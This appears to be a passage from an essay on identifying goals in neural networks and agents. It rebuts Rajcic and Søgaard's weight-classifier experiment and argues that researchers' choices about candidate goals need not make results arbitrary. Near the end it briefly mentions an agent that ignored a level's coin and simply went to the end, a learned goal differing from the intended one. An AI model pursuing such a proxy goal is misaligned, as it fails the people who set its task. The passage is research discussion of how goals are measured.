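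Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and gave the networks' weights to another classifier. That classifier identified which task a network had learnt no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest. A network's weights determine everything it does, and they made both tasks easy enough for the networks to learn. Anyone could probably have sorted the networks by giving each one examples from both tasks and seeing which it classified correctly. The weights therefore contained the information, but in a form the classifier could not use. Different internal processes rule out a single probe that works on every system, but researchers can still study one system at a time, as Mini and colleagues did.

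A result can depend on a researcher's choices without being arbitrary, which is the best reply to the more general argument. A researcher has to think of "move right" and "reach the wall" as possible goals before she can compare them, but whether the agent stops at the wall or runs through it doesn't depend on which framework she prefers.

The same goes for overlapping goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), two rats both want a big yellow cheese, but each also wants a different small cheese. An experimenter need only watch which small cheese each rat goes for to tell their goals apart. She could also offer the mouse in Rajcic and Søgaard's example a yellow sponge to find out whether it is following the colour.

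This reply does not guarantee that researchers have thought of the right candidates. Those comparing colour with shape had no reason to consider the green channel until the results failed to fit. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings, but they would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations without trying to identify their goals. Someone still has to decide what the simulation should vary, however. A simulation that always put the coin at the end of the level would never have shown that the agent was ignoring the coin.
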